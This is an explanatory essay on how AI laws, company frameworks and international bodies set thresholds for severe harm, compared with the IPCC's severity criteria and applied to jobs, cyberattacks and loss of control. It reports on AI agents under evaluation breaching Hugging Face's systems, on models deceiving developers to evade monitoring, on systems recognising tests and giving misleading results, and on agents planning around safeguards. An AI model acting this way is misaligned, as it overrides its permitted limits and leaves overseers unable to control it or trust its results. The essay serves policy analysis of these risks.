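AI laws and company safety policies mostly use fixed tests of severity, often a number of casualties or a sum of money. The casualty figure can be one death, more than 50 or several thousand, depending largely on what the test is for.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models, which take an enormous amount of computing to train, to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

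- It is foreseeable and material.
- The model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act would have to be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

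The law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A lawful military strike that killed 200 people with a model's help would therefore not count, however severe it was.

Because of the single-incident condition, a model could contribute to 40 deaths in each of ten separate incidents, 400 in total, without any incident reaching the threshold. One incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would reach it.

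If the two limits, 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage, are about equally bad, each casualty is equivalent to about $20 million of damage. The legislature did not say that they are equally bad, and it may have just picked round numbers.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definition almost word for word. It specifies that a fall in share value is not a loss of property. Otherwise, a harmless but embarrassing malfunction could pass the $1 billion threshold if it led investors to sell the developer's shares. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

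New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor, Kathy Hochul, reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the compromise between Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, which replaced much of the text with wording similar to California's. This political compromise lowered the threshold to 50 deaths, apparently without any new evidence about AI harms.

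Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve much less harm. A developer has to report an incident if even one person is hurt because it lost control of a model, or because someone stole or tampered with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if it harms nobody, provided this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for the report and New York 72 hours.

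### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, sets a far higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

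Economic damage also covers more than property damage. The output that businesses lose in a power cut would clearly count as economic damage, but a court might not accept it as a loss of property.

Before OpenAI tracks a risk closely, the risk has to meet five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
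3. *Severe*: the harm could reach the threshold.
4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Three areas met all five criteria in the 2025 version: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not, so OpenAI put them in a lower group that it only researches. Its reasons were that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information and that fissile material is hard to get, not that a nuclear explosion would be less than severe.

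OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described this change in terms of mass manipulation. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. It added that many of these risks need solutions from society as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that OpenAI must still respond to the risks itself, even if society also needs to. He pointed out that the earlier version had a "critical" level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

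This objection is strong because such a model could plausibly do severe harm, so the exclusion probably has to rest on one of the other criteria. OpenAI could have argued that false beliefs spread slowly enough for people to correct them, but it does not mention this in its explanation.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. The systemic risks it covers include the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, is one of its four risk categories. OpenAI explains that the older framework reflects the company's own practices and so may define catastrophic risk differently. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the older one the foundation of its approach to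 the most serious risks.

A cyberattack that killed 200 people would therefore pass one of the company's thresholds and fall far below the other. The second framework lists four categories. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of them, but describes its method for the fourth, manipulation, as still in the early stages.

The older framework may soon change too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity.

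OpenAI credits Meta with part of the idea for its criteria. Meta's own criteria, in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, are whether an outcome is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The framework has no criterion for measurability, but it requires a threat scenario that Meta can simulate. Meta describes catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, but gives no number of deaths or dollars. The IPCC's 2022 list similarly includes irreversibility under magnitude.

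### Systemic risks and serious incidents in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines *systemic risk* without numbers. Emergo by UL, a medical device consultancy, quotes the definition. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

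The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security treats the elements of the Act's definition as essential and adds six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
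- It can compound, or set off a chain of other risks.
- The harm is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

This is the closest any AI instrument comes to the IPCC's list. Both include speed, cascading effects and irreversibility, and a model's reach is similar to exposure, since it affects how many people a failure could harm. Like the IPCC, the drafters did not weight these characteristics or require a minimum number of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

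The Code also names four risks that developers who sign it must assess in any case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Act has a separate definition of a *serious incident*, for harm that has already happened. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

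- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough. For a breach of fundamental rights, the definition sets no minimum size at all.

The reporting deadlines rank harms differently from how many people would. The law firm BCLP lists a limit of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The order probably reflects urgency, since a quick warning about a failing power grid may protect other grids, while a report cannot reverse a death. Treating the deadlines as a scale of severity would therefore mean ranking a power failure as worse than a death.

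### Incidents and disasters in the OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* in 2024 so that governments could record AI harms consistently. The paper defines an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an *AI incident* as one that has. Its definition of a *serious* incident is close to the EU's, except that a violation of rights counts only if it is serious.

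The OECD's one further level is the *AI disaster*, a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Suppose the same software fault shuts down one of a city's twenty hospitals and the only clinic on a remote island. The city sends its patients elsewhere, while the island has to call for help from abroad. Only the island's failure would be a disaster, even if the same number of people died in both places.

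The tests can give very different results for the same event. In one hypothetical case, an AI agent evades its operator's control and disables a city's water supply for a week. Thirty people die and nobody else is seriously hurt. Repairs cost $200 million, and businesses lose $3 billion of output.

| Test | Does the harm meet it? |
|---|---|
| California and New York, size of a catastrophic risk | No, unless lost output counts as lost property |
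| California and New York, critical safety incident | Yes, because loss of control caused a death |
| EU, serious incident | Yes |
| OECD, serious incident | Yes |
| OECD, disaster | Yes, if it strained the city's capacity to cope |
| OpenAI, severe harm | No, by a wide margin |

### Two scientific assessments without a severity test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest AI equivalent of an IPCC assessment. It groups risks by how they arise: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It does not rank the risks or set a common test for which ones are severe.

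The report probably lacks a ranking because the evidence is weak. A ranking would have to compare AI-assisted fraud, which is already happening, with a loss of control whose probability experts dispute. The report's aim of giving policymakers evidence without recommending particular policies cannot explain the lack of a ranking on its own, because the IPCC has much the same aim and still singles out key risks. The report does make one selection, by concentrating on risks at the frontier of what AI can do.

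The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its resolution calls for the 40-member panel to produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase close to the IPCC's own rule. The resolution includes no criteria for severity and does not require the panel to rank risks, so the panel can develop its own test.

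### The AI tests against the IPCC's criteria

The table leaves out these two assessments because they have no test to compare. A dash means that a test has no such criterion.

| Criterion | California and New York, catastrophic risk | EU, systemic risk | EU, serious incident | OpenAI, tracked risk | Meta, catastrophic outcome | OECD, serious incident or disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Significant impact, spread at scale | One death, or other serious harm | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Large-scale and devastating | One death, or other serious harm |
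| Irreversibility | – | Contributing characteristic | For infrastructure only | Irremediable, unless immediate | Part of magnitude; also as for OpenAI | For infrastructure only |
| Likelihood | Foreseeable and material | Developers estimate it | – | Plausible | Plausible | – |
| Timing | – | Speed | – | Immediate, unless irremediable | As for OpenAI | – |
| Vulnerability | – | – | – | – | – | Implied in capacity to cope |
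| Ability to respond | – | Harm may outpace the response | – | Lack of feasible remedies | As for OpenAI | Capacity to cope, for disasters |
| Importance | Lives and property | Listed public interests | Listed interests | Lives and the economy | – | Listed interests |

Magnitude is the only criterion that appears in every column. Likelihood is common in tests that look ahead, but usually only as a low minimum. A risk with a 2% chance and one with a 60% chance can both be "plausible", and OpenAI's five criteria do not treat the second as worse. For the IPCC, a higher probability makes a risk greater. The EU's Code comes closer to the IPCC's approach because it calls for developers to estimate likelihood.

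Irreversibility appears in most of the columns but rarely decides the result. In the EU's and the OECD's tests for incidents, it applies only to infrastructure. OpenAI requires a harm to be either immediate or irreversible, so a slow harm that can be remedied fails the criterion, however large. The laws in California and New York do not include irreversibility. The destruction of an archive worth $900 million would not meet their thresholds, even if it held the only records of a people's history.

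Vulnerability is the least common criterion in these definitions. All the numerical thresholds are absolute totals, so 51 casualties have the same weight in a country of 10,000 people as in California. A practical reason for this is that a developer may release one model to users all over the world and cannot assess every community it might harm. But ignoring vulnerability can hide the people most at risk, since a cyberattack that a large bank survives could close a small town's only clinic.

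Each test's list of what counts as harm reflects a judgment about importance, although none of the tests makes importance a separate criterion. The EU and the OECD include harm to rights and the environment, while California counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. If an AI system wrongly denied housing to a million people, that could therefore count as a serious incident in the EU but not as a catastrophic risk in California.

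### Tests that the IPCC does not use

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be *measurable* has no counterpart in the IPCC's criteria. O'Neill and colleagues listed losses they considered difficult to measure, such as the loss of Indigenous knowledge. OpenAI needs measurements because it has to decide before a release whether a model is dangerous enough to require safeguards, and it can't base that decision on a risk it can't test for. The danger is that a company prepares for the harms it can test for, which may not be the worst ones. OpenAI's list of research categories reduces this danger if risks can move from it to the tracked list.

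OpenAI's *net new* criterion partly matches the IPCC's instruction to its authors to count only the risk that climate change adds. OpenAI similarly wants to exclude harm that would occur without frontier AI, but it asks whether the outcome was possible before, while the IPCC subtracts the existing harm. Suppose online fraud costs $400 billion a year and AI raises that to $600 billion. The IPCC's method would count the extra $200 billion. Under OpenAI's criterion, the outcome is new if it is described as "online fraud on a scale of $600 billion", but not if it is described as "online fraud".

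OpenAI could also relax its safeguards if another company released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announced the change, did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the competitor. This makes sense for a company that controls only its own models, but it would be strange in a climate assessment, because a flood is just as severe if another was coming anyway.

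The IPCC's list also lacks California's and New York's conditions about how the harm happens. A drought that kills 51 people is equally severe whether or not it involved a particular kind of misconduct. A law needs such conditions because it imposes duties on a particular company, which can be responsible only for harm that its model helped to cause. The IPCC's criteria don't include the EU's last characteristic either, that a few people could do enormous damage, probably because no small group can cause a heatwave.

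### How purpose shapes the test

A law that punishes people needs a threshold they can recognise. In New York, a large developer has 72 hours to decide whether to report an incident, and failing to report one carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the law required reports of harm that was "severe in context", as the IPCC might put it, lawyers acting in good faith could easily disagree about which incidents qualified.

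A sharp threshold treats 50 casualties and 51 differently, although no one thinks that the extra casualty turns an accident into a catastrophe. The threshold is also less sharp in practice, because developers have to plan for accidents that have not happened. Anyone can count casualties after an accident, but developers must judge beforehand whether the risk is "foreseeable and material", and a casualty number cannot settle that judgment.

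A company framework has to apply even earlier, because safeguards need to be in place before thousands of people die. OpenAI therefore uses its definition of severe harm only to choose what to track, and bases its decisions about particular models on what they can do, whether or not they have harmed anyone. A model that could help a novice create a known biological threat is rated "high" and needs safeguards before release. A model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one is rated "critical" and needs safeguards even during development.

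The test for AI research is far removed from casualties. One sign that a model has reached the "critical" level is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI worries that risks could then appear faster than its staff could find and reduce them. This concern is about timing and the ability to respond, which matter much less in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

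A scientific assessment triggers no penalty or safeguard, so scientists can describe severity by degrees, attach conditions, report disagreement and, unlike compliance officers, leave hard cases undecided.

A test designed for one purpose can therefore fail badly at another. If governments required incident reports only above OpenAI's threshold, developers could stay silent about an accident that killed 900 people. If OpenAI stopped development whenever a single death was possible, it could hardly develop anything. So the gap between a threshold of one death and one of thousands is weaker evidence of a disagreement about values than it seems.

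### Who chose the thresholds

Elected politicians chose the numbers in California and New York. The findings at the start of SB 53 list some of the values behind the law, including balancing AI's benefits against its risks and not burdening smaller companies, but give no reason for setting the limit at 50 people or $1 billion.

The EU's legislators wrote the Act, but experts drafted the Code. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts appointed by the European Commission. The safety and security chapter names nine of them. One is Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the Code and the report are not wholly independent views of which AI risks matter. The Act names fundamental rights and public health as things to protect, but it does not specify how much harm to them is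 "significant". Developers who sign the Code make that judgment first.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scenarios for severe harm and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders make the final decisions, and a committee of its board oversees them. OpenAI is therefore judging risks from products it wants to sell. Unlike the two states, it gives a reason for its high threshold, but the reason doesn't explain why it pairs thousands of people with hundreds of billions of dollars. If those figures were 2,000 people and $200 billion, for example, the implied rate would be $100 million per casualty, five times California's.

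The casualty threshold could be reconsidered more easily in New York than in California. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office must include any updates to the law that it recommends in its annual report, due from 2028, and these could include a change to the number of casualties.

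## Applying the IPCC criteria to three AI harms

The severity tests in AI laws and company policies mostly ignore how vulnerable the victims are, and the IPCC's criteria could fill such gaps. Researchers who propose borrowing from the IPCC for AI have mostly drawn on its organisation or its concept of risk, and much less on its criteria for severity.

### Proposals to borrow from the IPCC

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) takes up an earlier proposal to adapt the IPCC's concept of risk to AI. It derives risk from hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Likelihood depends on the factors that increase the hazard and the measures that limit it. Severity depends on the intensity of the hazard, the system exposed to it, and the vulnerability of that system and its users.

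Suppose a city uses AI to screen applications for housing benefit. Biased training data would increase the hazard, and review by a human official would be a response. An assessor could use the risk model to judge which of two screening systems is riskier, but would still need a standard for how many wrongful refusals count as severe.

"Vulnerability" can also mean something different in AI than it does in climate assessment. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023) defines it as the features of an AI system or related artefact that make it susceptible to a hazard. For the IPCC, vulnerability belongs to the people, ecosystems or other things of value that could suffer harm. An assessor using the first definition would look for a flaw in the city's software, while one using the IPCC's would look for an applicant who has no savings. Both are worth finding, but the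 severity of a wrongful refusal depends mainly on the applicant.

Other proposals draw on the IPCC as an institution. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a series of pilot projects at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, based on lessons from the IPCC's process. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* predates the United Nations' own AI panel. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the IAPS paper recommends several complementary reports, because countries differ in their priorities and expertise, and would involve policymakers as the IPCC does.

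*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also acknowledges the appeal of an IPCC for AI, which could combine the results of independently developed risk models. But the paper notes that the IPCC's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and that the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to apply similar pressure, and they could dispute a severity threshold as easily as a forecast.

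The closest thing to a common severity scale for AI risks comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, which also influenced how the IPCC elicited expert judgments for the Reasons for Concern. In three rounds between September and November 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or the global collapse of democracy.

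The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. These estimates may be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves and may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

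### A template for AI risks

The following trial is only an illustration, adapted from the template that O'Neill and colleagues gave to the Sixth Assessment teams. Neither the IPCC nor any AI body has carried it out or endorsed its ratings.

1. Name the risk, including who would suffer the harm.
2. Choose a metric and a past event to compare the harm with.
3. Mark the criteria that matter most, and explain why the threatened thing is important instead of leaving that row empty.
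4. State the severity conditions as levels of AI capability, exposure and vulnerability, and safeguards.
5. List the facts and the values that would change the rating.

In the fourth step, AI capability replaces warming, and safeguards replace adaptation. Safeguards match adaptation only loosely, because adaptation protects people from a changing climate, while safeguards include both a developer's restrictions on its model and protections such as a hospital's paper records. Counting the developer's restrictions both as lower capability and as a safeguard would make the risk look too small, so capability here means what a model could do without restrictions.

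For capability, "low" means the level of the best models in late 2026, "medium" means what would follow from a few more years of progress at the recent pace, and "high" means a system that outperforms people at almost everything. For safeguards, "low" means that today's trends continue. This section follows the Sixth Assessment in counting only added harm, which here means the harm that AI adds.

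| Risk | AI capability | Exposure and vulnerability | Safeguards | Scope | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Medium | High | Low | Young people in certain occupations | Low |
| Cyberattack on one essential service | Low | High | Low | Places that recover slowly | Medium |
| Cyberattack on many services at once | Medium | High | Low | Broad | Low |
| Permanent loss of human control | High | High | Low | Broad | Low |

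These severity conditions, like the IPCC's, are neither forecasts nor a ranking.

### Fewer entry-level jobs for young workers

Employers have hired fewer young people in some occupations where AI can do much of the work, but economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. In its preliminary July report, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI could displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital unless countries invest in skills and labour-market institutions. The panel also noted that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. This is a good reason to doubt that work will run out, but those jobs appeared over 73 years, and people finishing college this year need work now.

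The obvious approach is to count the jobs lost and compare the total with losses in a recession. In a hypothetical country, a million people in their early twenties have jobs.

| Occupations | Young people's jobs at first | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed to AI | 200,000 | 170,000 | −15% |
| All others | 800,000 | 760,000 | −5% |

If the exposed occupations had shrunk by only 5%, like the other occupations, they would have lost 10,000 jobs instead of 30,000. The other 20,000 are a first estimate of the jobs lost to AI. If this age group lost 80,000 jobs in the last recession, it has lost a quarter as many to AI. Those 20,000 jobs are 2% of all young people's jobs, but 10% of those in the exposed occupations.

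The estimate could be wrong in either direction. High interest rates may have hurt software companies more than other employers, so AI may have caused fewer than 20,000 of the losses. But if AI also reduced hiring in the other occupations, subtracting their 5% decline leaves out part of AI's effect. Some young people who would have become programmers may have found other work, perhaps for less pay.

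Timing and persistence matter most here. Most employers start hiring again after a recession, but they may not if AI keeps improving. A company that hires no beginners for ten years will have few experienced people to promote, so the harm could spread to the company. On the imaginary figures, the loss would be serious but not yet severe for the country. It could become severe for the exposed group if it grew as large as the loss in a recession and lasted.

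Evidence that hiring had fallen just as much at companies that don't use AI would lower the rating, while evidence that the young people affected still earned less five years later would raise it. The rating also depends on the assessor's values. An assessor who cares about total income could offset the lost wages against cheaper services for everyone else. Another might think that a first job gives a young person independence as well as pay, or that one generation should not bear most of the loss. A third might count only people whom the loss pushes below the poverty line, an absolute standard that O'Neill and colleagues allowed their teams to use.

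The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment at 11%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against AI risks. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including financial loss, but job loss is not one of them. If a million young people each lost $20,000 a year for five years, their losses would reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion. The threshold for deaths is one million. Taken literally, these thresholds equate one death with $100,000, while California's equate one casualty with $20 million.

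Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. The 11% is therefore better evidence of experts' worry about unemployment than of how much harm they expect from it.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks on essential services

Attackers could use AI to interrupt electricity, water or hospital care. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that criminals have already used AI to assist in cyberattacks and warns that advanced systems could let novices do the same. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, or 12% if pragmatic measures are taken. But that category also includes biological and autonomous weapons, so neither number is an estimate for attacks on a power grid alone.

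The formula from the European Commission's study of floods and power cuts works for attacks as well, because the customers lose the same electricity. Suppose an attack cuts off a million people for ten days, in a country where yearly output per person is $40,000:

$40,000 ÷ 365 × 1,000,000 people × 10 days ≈ $1.1 billion.

If engineers restored the power in two days, the loss would be about $220 million. The ability to respond thus changes the loss from the same attack by a factor of five. The formula overstates business losses, since some work continues without power, and it leaves out deaths. A suitable comparison would be the longest power cut a storm has caused in the same region.

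If AI raises the expected frequency of a ten-day power cut like this from once in 20 years to once in 5, the expected loss rises by $165 million a year, from $55 million to $220 million.

A storm usually strikes one region, but a cyberattack can reach every place that uses the same software. If 20 hospitals each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail together is 1 in 10⁴⁰. If they all depend on one program that has a 1% chance of failing that day, the chance is 1 in 100. A hospital in trouble can normally send its patients to another hospital, but not if that one has failed too. An assessment of exposure therefore needs to cover shared suppliers as well as the number of patients.

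The mechanism is familiar from ordinary power cuts and software failures, which justifies medium confidence that an attack could be severe for a town that recovers slowly. The claim that AI will make simultaneous attacks on many services common has less support. The rating should fall if hospitals can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and rise if the flaws go unrepaired for months.

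People could accept all these facts and still disagree about the rating. Some would consider a billion dollars of lost business worse than three deaths in a hospital, and others the reverse. Many people also think deliberate harm is worse than an accident with the same result. The IPCC's criteria don't include intent, so an assessor who wanted to consider it would have to do so under importance.

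### Loss of human control over advanced AI

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on this risk. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By this definition, an operator who cannot stop a faulty program for an hour has lost control of it. The risk rated here is the much narrower one that people permanently lose control over systems that can keep them from regaining it.

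The panel's brief concerned an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions for loss of control were all present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

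Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the AI panel presents a company's failure as a technical problem with the model. In their view, the developers gave the system a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly, so it did what they had built it to do. They would rely on corporate liability, which gives governments grounds to act without first settling whether AI threatens humanity.

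This dispute matters a good deal for the likelihood of a permanent loss of control and the ability to respond to it, but has little bearing on how bad it would be. If carelessness fully explains the breach, fines and lawsuits might make such breaches rare. But if training leads agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, even careful companies will have the problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thinks the incident involved neglected security practices but also sees evidence for the second, more worrying explanation. The incident is evidence that control can fail, but not that it can fail permanently, because people stopped the agents.

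No past event is a good comparison. Human extinction would kill 10,000 out of every 10,000 people, 2,500 times the upper end of the IPCC health team's threshold. But a permanent loss of control need not kill anyone, and an assessor who counts only deaths would then miss it. People might live long and comfortable lives and still have no say in how AI systems ran the world. Some would consider that almost as bad as extinction, while others might accept it in exchange for health and wealth.

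Estimates of the probability differ widely, partly because they describe different events. All the figures in the table come from Saeri and colleagues, who cite forecasting tournaments for the last two.

| Event | By | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from AI misalignment, no new measures | 2030 | About 17% |
| The same, with pragmatic measures | 2030 | 9% |
| A catastrophe with about 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
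| Human extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% |

None of these is the probability of a permanent loss of control. The first two cover much smaller disasters, such as a financial loss of just over $100 billion, and the last two exclude a loss of control in which few people die. In its brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, the panel concludes that there is no reliable estimate.

The rating would fall if there were a reliable way to detect hidden goals in AI systems, and rise if agents kept running outside a test for weeks despite their operators' efforts to stop them.

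### What could play the part of warming

The IPCC could describe the hazard behind all eight groups of risks with one number, the amount of warming, but AI has no accepted equivalent. Scientists measure warming in the same unit everywhere, know a good deal about how it affects heat and sea level, and can project it from emissions.

*Training compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is the easiest candidate to measure. California and New York already use it to decide which models their laws cover. But compute, like emissions, is an input, and the danger depends on what it produces, as climate danger depends on warming. The relation between compute and capability also keeps changing. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a developer could match today's best model in three years with an eighth of the compute, and the new model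 might fall below a threshold set today. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes continuing progress to new training techniques and to the additional computing that models use when they answer, which training compute does not include.

A *capability index*, which combines a model's scores on many tests, is closer to warming because it measures the result. But an average can hide dangerous abilities. A model that scores 90 in biology and 50 in programming has the same average as one with the reverse scores, although the first may be more useful for making a weapon and the second for breaking into a hospital's computers. The panel also warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which isn't a problem when measuring temperature. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly,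 benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

A third candidate is the length of tasks AI can complete. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks doubled every four to seven months. If this continued for two years, AI systems would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing 11-hour tasks at the slower rate, or 64-hour tasks at the faster rate. Assessors could use the two rates as low and high scenarios, much as the IPCC uses emissions pathways, but only for risks that depend on software skills.

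The best solution may be to measure capability separately for each risk rather than on a single scale. For jobs, the measure could be the share of entry-level work that AI does well and cheaply enough for employers to use it. For cyberattacks, it could be the skill and time an attacker needs, and for loss of control, how often agents evade monitoring in realistic tests. Each measure would also have to reflect who has access to the model, because an unreleased model, unlike warming, does not reach everyone.

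The drawback is that nobody could then draw one diagram showing which risks become severe at which level of AI progress. Such a diagram would help policymakers decide when to act, but one based on a misleading index would be worse than none. Training compute could keep a smaller role, as a quick way to find the developers that regulators should examine first.

### Causes, attackers and ageing evidence

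Climate scientists can simulate a world without the extra greenhouse gases and compare it with the real one. Economists have no comparable model of today's economy without AI, and investigators of a cyberattack may never learn which tools the attackers used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says that for the vast majority of AI risks, there is still only limited data on how common and severe the harms are.

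Researchers could help clarify how much AI contributes to a harm by comparing companies that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late. Governments could help by requiring incident reports to describe what the AI contributed. Until that evidence is available, an assessor can publish a rating with low confidence, as the IPCC did for armed conflict.

Adversaries are a harder problem because, unlike a river, they look for weak points in the defences. If banks improve their security, attackers may turn to clinics, so the banks' records will improve while the total harm stays the same. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* has a category for risks that a protective measure creates, and the IPCC also counts risks from responses, so either method could include the risk of attackers changing targets. But past attack rates remain a poor guide to future ones. The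 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI raises a similar doubt about AI agents, which may learn to understand today's safeguards and plan around them.

Assessors can allow for this by making the severity conditions relative. For example, "attackers find flaws faster than hospitals repair them" stays meaningful when both sides get better tools, unlike "attackers have a model of a certain size". Assessors can also pay skilled teams to attack a defence before relying on it.

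Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Saeri and colleagues began their survey in September 2025 and published it in June 2026. If task lengths doubled every four to seven months, they grew by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8 in that time. An assessment on the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years would be even more out of date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may get the evidence they need for a decision only after it is too late to make it.

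The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes short briefs between its main reports, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the website for its *Preliminary Report*. Only the parts of an assessment that depend on current AI systems, such as capability and likelihood, need revising every few months. The definition of a severe power cut can stay the same for years, and so can a finding about the damage ten days without electricity would cause.

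### When likelihood decides the rating

Extinction exceeds every threshold of severity, from California's 50 casualties to OpenAI's thousands, so its rating would depend on its likelihood, which is also what experts disagree about most. Saeri and colleagues found that the typical expert's average expectation was close to "substantial" harm, the middle level, but that experts differed sharply over the chance of a catastrophe.

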